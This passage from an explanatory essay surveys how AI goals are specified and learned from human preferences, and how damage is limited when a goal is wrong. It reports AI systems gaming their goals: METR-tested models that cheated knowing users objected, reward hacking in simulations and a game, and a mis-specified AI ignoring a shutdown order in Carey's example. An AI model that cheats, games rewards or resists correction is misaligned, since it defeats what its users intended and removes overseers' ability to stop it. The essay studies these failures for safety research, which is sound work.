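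Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate on a public question. They simulated the assembly with Llama-3.3-70B, which played six Americans for each question, using profiles drawn from census data. Each simulated citizen voted without any discussion. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce the split of votes on about 10,000 questions. On about 2,500 other questions, the smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

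This shows that developers can move a model's stated preferences quite far towards a chosen target. But the target itself may not have been right, because the votes were one language model's predictions of what Americans would say. The same problem arises when an AI designs policies to win votes and language models stand in for the voters. The retrained model also chose the option it had scored highest in only 30% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6%, so bringing its stated preferences closer to the assembly's may have had a limited effect on what it would do.

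### Does understanding people solve the problem?

The older worry about specification was partly that machines would not understand what people mean. In a classic example that Mazeika and colleagues recall, an AI told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. Current chatbots can explain why the family would object. Some people therefore think specification is largely solved, because nobody has to write a complete formula for welfare if the model already knows, at least roughly, what people would accept.

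The usual reply is that a model can understand a value without acting on it. The models METR tested recognized that users did not want them to cheat, but cheated anyway. Mazeika and colleagues similarly argue that the problem of learning human values remains unsolved because models develop preferences of their own. GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives would be an example if it affects the model's decisions, but they did not test whether it does.

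A better version of the optimists' argument does not require the model itself to pursue what people want. Builders could ask a model to predict whether the public would accept each policy, and use its answer as the specified goal for another AI. This approach depends on how accurate the predictions are. The agreement between GPT-4.1 and the experts is encouraging, as is the agreement with lay people on pairs of homelessness cases.

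Other results count against it. If a threat or a word limit changes which allocation a model recommends, builders have to decide which of its answers to use as the goal. Claude's and GPT-4o's answers on pensions differ too much for both to be close to what Spaniards want. In the CPR example, the judges followed the wording of a rule where most people would have seen its purpose, though the researchers had asked them whether the answers complied with the rule, not whether they were good.

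The allocation studies can't show which side is right, because the models did not have to predict what people would choose. The budget prompt, for instance, gave each model the role of a public policy expert. GPT-4o's pension budget may reflect a judgment that the budget was wise but unpopular, or a failure to predict that people would object.

A better experiment would have a representative sample of Spaniards divide the budget, then have a model predict their average answer and, separately, make its own division. Suppose the public gave pensions 40% and the model allocated 15%. If it had predicted 38%, it could predict people's preferences but didn't follow them. If it had predicted 15%, it would have failed to predict those preferences. The models in these studies are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer models might predict better.

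Even good predictions of approval might not be safe to optimise, because of Goodhart's law. An AI that searches for the policy with the highest predicted approval will tend to pick one that people like less than predicted. Builders would have to keep checking the predictions against real people's choices, particularly for the policies that score best.

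## Can an AI learn the right goal from people's choices?

Builders can train an AI on people's actual choices, which is called preference learning, instead of relying on a language model's guess about what people want. This avoids having to set the weights, one of the hardest parts of writing a goal by hand. Many people who couldn't say how many hours of travel are worth one death could still say which of two road schemes they prefer.

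Somebody still has to interpret people's choices, because people make mistakes, choose some things only as a means to others, and disagree with one another. Any of these can make the learned goal wrong, even when there is plenty of data and people have been honest.

### From comparisons to a score

A common method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In their experiments, an AI controlled a simulated robot or played a video game without seeing the true score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. They picked the better clip, called the two equal or said they could not compare them. A second network, the reward model, learned from these answers to score the AI's behaviour. The AI then learned by trial and error to raise its total score from the reward model, and people compared clips of its new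 behaviour.

The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training works backwards from the recorded answers to the scores that make them most likely. If 73 out of 100 residents prefer a new bus timetable to the old one, and there are no other comparisons, the best-fitting scores are about 1 apart. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better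 clip is obvious.

With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. It is unclear how to write a formula for a good backflip, but people can recognize one.

Public policies are harder to judge this way. A person can watch an entire backflip in two seconds, but comparing two pension reforms requires predicting what each will do over several decades.

### Pushing the learned score too far

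Goodhart's law applies to learned scores too, because an AI that maximises one can move away from the behaviour that people have compared.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a language model is optimised against a reward model trained on preferences. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. The stand-in compared answers from a language model, and the researchers trained other reward models on those comparisons. When they optimised the language model against one of these trained models, that model's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell.

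In one version, the language model wrote many answers and kept whichever had the highest learned score. The improvement according to the stand-in then roughly followed this formula:

improvement = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the improvement peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and is back to zero when *d* is 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more improvement before the decline.

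The numbers probably don't apply to today's models or to real people. But the learned score alone didn't show when to stop.

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented the AI from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This finding supports checking an AI's top-ranked policies with people as it learns.

### Learning by watching

Builders can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that a person's behaviour would maximise. If a commuter always pays £5 extra for a train that is half an hour faster, the AI infers that half an hour is worth at least £5 to them.

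*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two problems with this. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently doesn't teach the robot well, because it never finds out where they keep the spare supplies.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of possible values for θ and updates its beliefs as it watches the human act. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it. The paper proves that the best joint strategy depends only on the current situation and the robot's beliefs about θ. This makes the game much easier to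 solve than most games with hidden information, though it can still be hard.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more:

| Human makes | Worth | Robot's best guess for θ | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
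| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| One of each | 1 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Without the robot, two staples would be the better choice. The human gives up 0.02 to show the robot that the two items matter about equally, and gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. Demonstrations designed to teach also worked better in simulated navigation tasks, although a program played the human.

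How the robot should interpret a person's choices depends on whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any such game, a robot that takes actions literally does better with a human who teaches than a robot that expects teaching does with a human who simply acts. In the office example, a robot that expected the best possible teaching would infer from a choice of two staples that θ was below about 0.446. If the human was simply acting and θ was 0.49, the robot would have ruled out the true value.

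This is a problem for a government that hopes to learn from everyday behaviour, because people do not choose a flat or a supermarket in order to teach officials anything. The game also has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the study of groups with competing goals to future work.

### Mistakes or values?

Suppose two people earn good salaries and save nothing for retirement. One cares little about old age, while the other cares a lot but keeps putting off opening a pension. An AI trying to help might enrol the second person automatically and leave the first alone, but the two have behaved the same way so far.

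*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing more of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. The paper divides a person into a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The AI observes only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. So even an AI that could predict everything a person would ever do could not work out what the person wants from behaviour alone.

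An AI that acts on a guess could therefore do great harm. If it assumes nothing about the planner, whatever it chooses, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

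| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they are doing at each moment | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what they are doing at each moment | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Would behave the same way whatever they wanted |

Each of these explanations takes hardly more information to write down than the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. Even if the AI found the realistic explanation, it could reverse both parts, giving the person the opposite values and a planner that works against those values. The reversed version would fit the behaviour equally well and be about as simple.

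The result about simplicity depends on measuring simplicity with a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also give arguments for their conjecture that a realistic explanation must be longer, but they do not prove it.

They do not conclude that learning from behaviour is hopeless. People often recognise a friend's mistakes and agree about them, so they must share assumptions that do not come from behaviour alone. Builders can give an AI similar assumptions, such as that failing to save is a mistake if the person later regrets it and would have saved if reminded.

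This reply seems right, and existing methods already make assumptions of this kind. The Bradley-Terry formula treats mistakes as random noise around a person's real preference, but many mistakes are not random. If most people put off saving, a reward model that uses the formula will learn that they do not care much about old age.

Better assumptions could correct this, but somebody has to choose them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. The AI's goal therefore depends partly on which choices its builders consider mistakes.

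A small example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their opinions about AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked 50 of the conversations. They identified 12 responses with factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. PRISM participants asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality, yet training on those two choices would have rewarded the less accurate answers.

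### Means or ends?

People can also mislead an AI without making any mistake. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the first case, an AI assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to introduce an error called conflation.

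They distinguish the reward of a state from its value. The reward *r* is what people get from being in the state. The value *V* also counts the rewards they can expect afterwards if they act well, compared with the long-run average. A learned reward function *r̂* conflates the two if:

*c r̂* + *k* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The number *c*, which must be positive, only changes the scale, and *k* only changes the starting point.

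Their main example has three states. In the common state, the AI earns nothing, and each attempt to leave has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, where it earns 20 before returning to the common state.

The right policy is always to move on. A full round takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

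Suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the AI get that far. Under the learned reward, moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The AI therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

It takes little conflation to produce an error of this size. Only differences in value matter, so the table sets the value of the common state to zero:

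| State | True reward | Value | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

The intermediate state is nearly as valuable as the terminal one because it leads straight there, so a 10% share of value raises its score from −1 to almost +1. With these numbers, conflation above about 6% traps the AI.

Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems. In Theorem 1, they show that any fixed degree of conflation in the three-state example leads to an average of −1 if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

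Theorem 2 shows how preference learning can produce conflation. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point, and their choices depend on what they expect to happen next. The standard method ignores these expectations, so it treats a promising state as a rewarding one. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

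Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. If ε is the chance of leaving the common state, an AI trained on such comparisons always ends up with −1 when the terminal reward is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). If that chance is 1 in 100, the threshold is about 1.01, far below a reward of 20.

Longer clips contain more actual reward, but the method still mixes that reward with value. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which an AI was trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. To complete the level, it had to use a ladder and get a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model gave it points for being close to success, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

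A job-training programme could go wrong in a similar way. People comparing two possible weeks in an unemployed person's life would probably prefer the one with a training course, because courses lead to jobs. An AI that learned to value the courses themselves could keep enrolling the same people, since anyone who found a job would leave the programme and stop adding to the AI's score.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They also designed the example to be sensitive to this error. The AI can rarely reach the high reward, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that is penalised but promising. In a programme without these features, the same error might do little harm.

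### One score for people who disagree

Builders usually pool comparisons from many people and train the reward model without data on who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of options, the standard method then ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is, in effect, the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

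Suppose 60% of people rank three policies X > Y > Z, and 40% rank them Y > Z > X:

| Policy | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.2 |

An AI that maximises the learned score picks Y, although most people prefer X. The formula gives each policy only one score, so it cannot reproduce all three pairwise results, and the best fit matches each policy's average win rate instead. That fit predicts that 42% of people would choose X over Y, when the true figure is 60%.

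Z changes the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without Z, X would win by 60 to 40, so whoever chooses the options can influence which one wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people can also gain by lying. If X's supporters claimed to like Y least, the averages would be 60% for X, 40% for Y and 50% for Z, and X would win.

If the aim is a policy that few people would strongly reject, Y may well be better than X, because 40% of people rank X last and nobody ranks Y last.

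Pooling does more harm when a minority has much more at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for each of 80 richer students and 50 points better for each of 20 poorer students. The total gain is 1,000 − 80 = 920 points, but the answer with the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

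Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average welfare, even with unlimited data. A comparison shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. The two rankings agree in some cases, for instance when individual differences follow the same random pattern for every option.

Asking people to rate each option in points would provide the missing information. But a few people with extreme ratings could then outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

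### Reward models that keep track of disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or used different standards when comparing options. To be cautious, the AI can then judge each option by a score near the bottom of its range.

They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. For half of the data, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one, but the reward models did not know which was which. The researchers then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

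| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the range did not help by itself, but using it cautiously cut the rate of harmful choices by almost half. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the test does not show how well the method handles people with different values.

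People differ on which values chatbots should have. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in more than 23%. Even the people who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some asked for reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular.

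People openly disagreed about other qualities. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them.

These figures reflect only what came to mind, so the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness may want it too. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately on which values the answers contained. The questions were about chatbots, not public policy.

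Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such varied wishes, though they did not train one to test this. Part of their argument seems too strong. They say that comparisons cannot capture the fact that many people want a behaviour only on request. But a chatbot's reward model is normally given the user's request, so it could learn that people like slang when they ask for it. Preferences are harder to learn when two people type the same request but one wants a warm, human-like reply and the other finds that creepy.

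Some newer methods are meant to predict how opinions vary across a population. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests this on 2,088 survey questions about topics such as governance, religion and the environment. It compares predicted answers with the real spread of answers in each country, for 28,763 country-question pairs. This is a better test than checking whether a model matches the average person. But a model that predicts survey answers accurately may still not predict which trade-offs people would accept, or how strongly they feel. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote in June 2026 that developers had not yet applied work on plural preferences to widely available models.

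They suggest that developers consider adapting chatbots to people with different values. This could work well because one user's answers need not affect anyone else's. But a city can't give each resident a different lockdown. In the example with X, Y and Z, even from a perfect model of everyone's preferences we would learn only that 60% rank X first and 40% rank it last, and somebody would still have to choose one.

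## What limits the damage when the goal is still wrong?

However builders arrive at a goal, it will probably still contain some error when the AI starts to act on it. They can try to limit the damage by having the AI treat its goal as a clue to what people want, stay close to behaviour people already accept, search less hard for the highest score, or let people revise the goal along the way. Each of these measures usually gives up some of the benefit a correct goal would have brought.

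### Treating the goal as a clue

An engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the function has no penalty for it. When the robot later meets lava on the shortest route, it drives into it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that the robot should treat Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants, and take into account where she expected to use it. She had only dirt and grass in mind, and a formula with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot can't conclude that she doesn't mind lava.

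The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a formula if it works well, by her true goal, in the conditions she has in mind. The probability that she writes formula *f* when her true goal is *g* is proportional to:

e^(β × the average score, by *g*, of the behaviour that *f* produces in those conditions)

A large β means Alice is good at writing formulas. The robot works backwards from her formula to a probability for each possible goal.

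These probabilities help only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose a shortcut across unknown ground saves 3 points, and the ground is worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The ground is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximizes its average score takes the shortcut, while one that plans for the worst case scores the shortcut at −7 and drives around.

In simulations with lava on 5% of the test map, cautious robots entered the lava less often than robots that took the formula literally, even when they had no sensor category for lava. But the same caution would keep them away from a giant pot of gold. A pandemic AI whose designers had considered only visible outbreaks would hesitate to impose strict rules while hospitals were empty, but also to use a new kind of vaccine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask the designer further questions.

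The designer may also be wrong about how the world works. Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons, and its designer is mistaken about which one leads to a safe outcome. Any reward function that looks right to her will send the robot to the unsafe outcome. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses this case to prove that there may be no reward function that works both in the world as she imagines it and in the real one. Her expectation that the robot will reach the safe outcome still applies in both.

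Their method assumes that the AI knows the user's beliefs about the world. The AI works out which policies would score best if those beliefs were true. The user may want to avoid any state that none of these policies reaches, and may want any state that all of them reach. The AI then looks for a policy that respects all these possible wishes in the real world. If it can't find one, it asks the user about the states that stand in the way, such as whether it really has to avoid one of them.

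This could catch the pandemic error. Officials who didn't know that tests can reveal an outbreak early would expect strict rules only once hospitals were filling up. They wouldn't have imagined a policy that combined strict rules with empty hospitals, so the AI would either avoid that combination or ask about it first.

In five kinds of grid puzzle, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, and it never chose a policy that violated the user's expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations per puzzle. The comparison is a little unfair, because the simplified version left out the probability calculations and could not ask questions. A program answered the questions in place of real users. Working out what one user believes about the world is hard, and it is harder for a public, whose members hold many conflicting beliefs.

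### When would an AI let people stop it?

Asking people is useful only if the AI accepts the answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study an AI that has a plan but is unsure what the plan is worth to a person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10, the person knows which, and switching off is worth 0:

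| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the AI believes, asking a person who never errs about a plan is at least as good as the alternatives, because that person stops only bad plans. Asking is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

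If the person can also be wrong, whether the AI should ask depends on which of them is wrong more often. In the example, an AI that is 95% confident should ask only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise notes that an AI has less incentive to defer if it is too certain what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

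Builders could make an AI defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. But it would then propose worse plans, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

The person may also know less than the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same result. The pandemic AI could be in this position, since it sees test results while the public sees empty hospitals. If the AI and the person can communicate only a limited amount, the AI may defer less than it would if they could not communicate at all.

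A more basic objection is that the true goal may not be among those the AI considers possible. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single wrong sign can cause this. An AI chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The AI has to learn θ from the person's instructions. But a programming error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ, so the AI expects the risky plan to be worth either 2 or 54. It prefers the risky plan whatever it learns about θ, and it ignores an order to shut down.

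In Carey's example, the error is present 10% of the time and θ equals 1 in half of cases. The resulting disasters lower the average outcome by 2.5 points, while the best outcome is worth only 2. An off switch that the AI may ignore makes no difference. If the builders hard-code the AI to obey the switch, the person can get an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the AI can reach its goal by a route where nobody can press the switch.

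The off-switch theorem is still correct, but it applies only to an AI whose beliefs about possible goals contain no such error, and people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that works as long as one small, verified piece of code is correct. That seems right, and the problem extends beyond off switches. An AI might be unsure how to weigh infections against jobs, while none of the goals it considers includes consent. It could then learn from a protest that people care more about jobs than it had assumed, but not that they wanted to be asked.

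### Staying near accepted behaviour

In a different approach, called regularisation, builders start from a base policy, meaning existing behaviour that people accept, and penalise the AI for moving away from it. This does not require the AI to know which goals are possible.

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, explains why this can work. It calls a proxy reasonable if its score has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. When people drive normally, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs when an AI optimising such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. The AI that parks a car on the slip road is reward hacking in this sense. Human drivers hardly ever park there, so we can infer little about the result from the usual link between speed and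 commuting time.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much people gain. With π₀ for the base policy, and with *S* and *I* for the average scores by the specified and intended goals:

(*I*(π) − *I*(π₀)) / σ_I ≥ (1/*r*) × [ (*S*(π) − *S*(π₀)) / σ_S − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²) ]

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The last term contains χ², which measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations and actions. It is calculated by dividing how often each combination occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the base policy, averaging these ratios under the new policy, and subtracting 1.

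Suppose a government has strict rules on 10% of days, an AI proposes strict rules on 40%, and nothing else about the days changes. Then χ² is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.67 − 1 = 1. If *r* is 0.8, the term to subtract is 0.6, so a policy that raises the specified score by 0.8 standard deviations must raise the intended one by at least 0.25. If the AI proposed strict rules on 90% of days, χ² would be about 7.1, and the formula would guarantee an improvement in the intended score only if the specified score rose by more than 1.6 standard deviations. The formula guarantees nothing if the AI does something that never happens under the base policy.

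The bound compares the situations the policies lead to, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, an AI can give slightly less insulin than the base policy each time and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure that compares only actions can give a similar guarantee.

They tested the idea on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and on a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better:

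| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as penalty on actions |
| True goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested |

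Without a penalty, the AI did worse than the base policy every time. Penalising only actions prevented most of the damage but did not improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. A penalty that compared situations as well as actions improved on the base policy in all three simulations. The two penalties are the same for the language model because the model gives a single answer to each prompt. The penalty in the table did slightly better than the one developers normally use, which scored 16.81.

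In the traffic and glucose simulations, the penalty on situations and actions achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true goal would have brought. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, perhaps because a good pandemic policy has to differ more from existing practice. These figures are for whichever penalty strength worked best. Designers who can't observe the true reward may not find that strength, and they would also have to estimate *r*. If the base policy is unfair, staying close to it preserves the unfairness.

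### Searching less hard and changing less

An AI can also limit the damage by not seeking the best possible score. Jessica Taylor proposed such a design, called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her proposal, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base policy that chooses at random among ordinary actions, such as the trades a human might make. It ranks these actions by how well they meet the specified goal, keeps the best 10% and picks one of them at random. The 10% is a share of the base policy's probability, so actions that the policy chooses more often take up more of it. If several actions tie at the cut-off, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their probability under the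 base policy.

A quantiliser that picks at random from the best 10% of actions makes no action more than ten times as likely as before, so expected harm can rise at most tenfold. When it keeps a fraction *q* instead, the limit is 1/*q*. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary trading plans would cause a crash, the quantiliser picks one of them at most 1 time in 100, even if they are all in the best 10%. An AI that always picked the highest-scoring plan might pick one of them every time.

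This guarantee holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm will be, but the base policy must be safe enough that ten times its expected harm is tolerable. The guarantee also covers only one choice. If a quantiliser chooses afresh every day, a harm that takes three particular actions in a row can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Builders can avoid this by having it choose one policy for the whole period, but then they need to give it a realistic range of whole-period policies. A quantiliser will also rarely pick a method that nobody would have thought of, though finding such methods is part of what people want from AI.

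An impact penalty lowers an AI's score the more the AI changes the world. One proposal that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe measures this change against the world as it would have been if the AI had never existed. They analyse a stricter rule, under which the AI must keep everything its goal leaves out exactly as it was. If the goal values the things it does include as people do in those circumstances, a higher score always makes people better off, so the loss that their earlier theorems predict for an incomplete goal cannot occur.

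On the website that ranks posts, however, the strict rule would achieve nothing. The site starts with diversity and well-being at 7 each and revenue and engagement at 1 each, which already uses all its resources. If diversity and well-being have to stay at 7, the AI cannot raise the total above 16, although 20 is possible.

Impact penalties favour the status quo because they count good changes as well as bad ones. If an AI prevents an epidemic, every life it saves adds to the penalty, because the penalty measures how far the world differs from how it would have been without the AI. People who do badly under current arrangements are harmed most. In Boston, a penalty on change would have protected parents' routines, but also a school timetable that gave White students better start times. Impact penalties are also hard to apply, because the AI has to leave alone things that nobody has listed.

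### Letting people revise the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider what happens if people can replace the goal or switch off the AI at regular intervals. This does not help against the worst possible AI, which could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces something outside its goal only when doing so frees resources for something the goal includes.

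People then have to decide which attributes to include in the goal at each review. For each attribute, they divide how much they would gain from slightly more of it by the resources this would use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this ratio the attribute's sensitivity. They prove that any small change the AI makes that raises its score also makes people better off if the goal covers the most sensitive attributes and values them as people do.

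On the website, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' goal was the right one at that point. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the total is 20. People keep the whole gain if they stop the AI then, but the total falls to 14.1 if they never review the goal.

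Revising the goal doesn't always lead to the best result. Suppose revenue, engagement and diversity are each at 4 and well-being is at 7.2, for a total of 19.2. The three lowest attributes are equally sensitive, but the goal can include only two, so the theorem doesn't identify a safe next step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining revision with the strict impact rule. The new goal covers one of the most sensitive attributes and the least sensitive one, such as revenue and well-being, and the AI keeps the other two fixed. Revenue and well-being both settle at 5.8, and the total rises to 19.7. Repeating this with other pairs brings the total to 20.

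These results assume that people can see the current state, know how much they care about each attribute and review the goal before the AI has changed much. They also assume that the AI won't interfere with the reviews, which raises the off-switch problem again. A government could review pandemic restrictions every week, but weekly reviews of a pension reform would show little because the harm might take decades to appear.

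When a review finds an error in the formula, people may be able to correct it without writing a new one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the 2025 paper with the insulin and lockdown examples, describes a method that keeps the designers' formula and learns a correction from people's comparisons. A formula can produce terrible policies even if it is wrong about only a few situations, so a small correction may be enough. In tests, the method needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learned the reward function from scratch. For the pandemic AI, it could keep the terms for infections and the economy and add a learned penalty for imposing strict rules while hospitals are empty.

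Such repairs may be needed often, since language models in the 2026 experiment wrote poor formulas even from very detailed descriptions. But corrections based on comparisons can introduce the errors of preference learning, such as rewarding a training course instead of the job it should lead to.

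## Should an AI do what serves people's values or what people would approve?

An AI that knew exactly how much people care about every possible outcome could still choose a policy they would reject, because it might disagree with them about what the policy will do.

Take a health programme that is worth +10 to people if it is safe and −100 if it is harmful. The AI and the public agree on both numbers, and doing nothing is worth 0. But people put the chance of harm at 20%, while the AI has studied the data and puts it at 1%:

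| Whose estimate | Chance of harm | Expected value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
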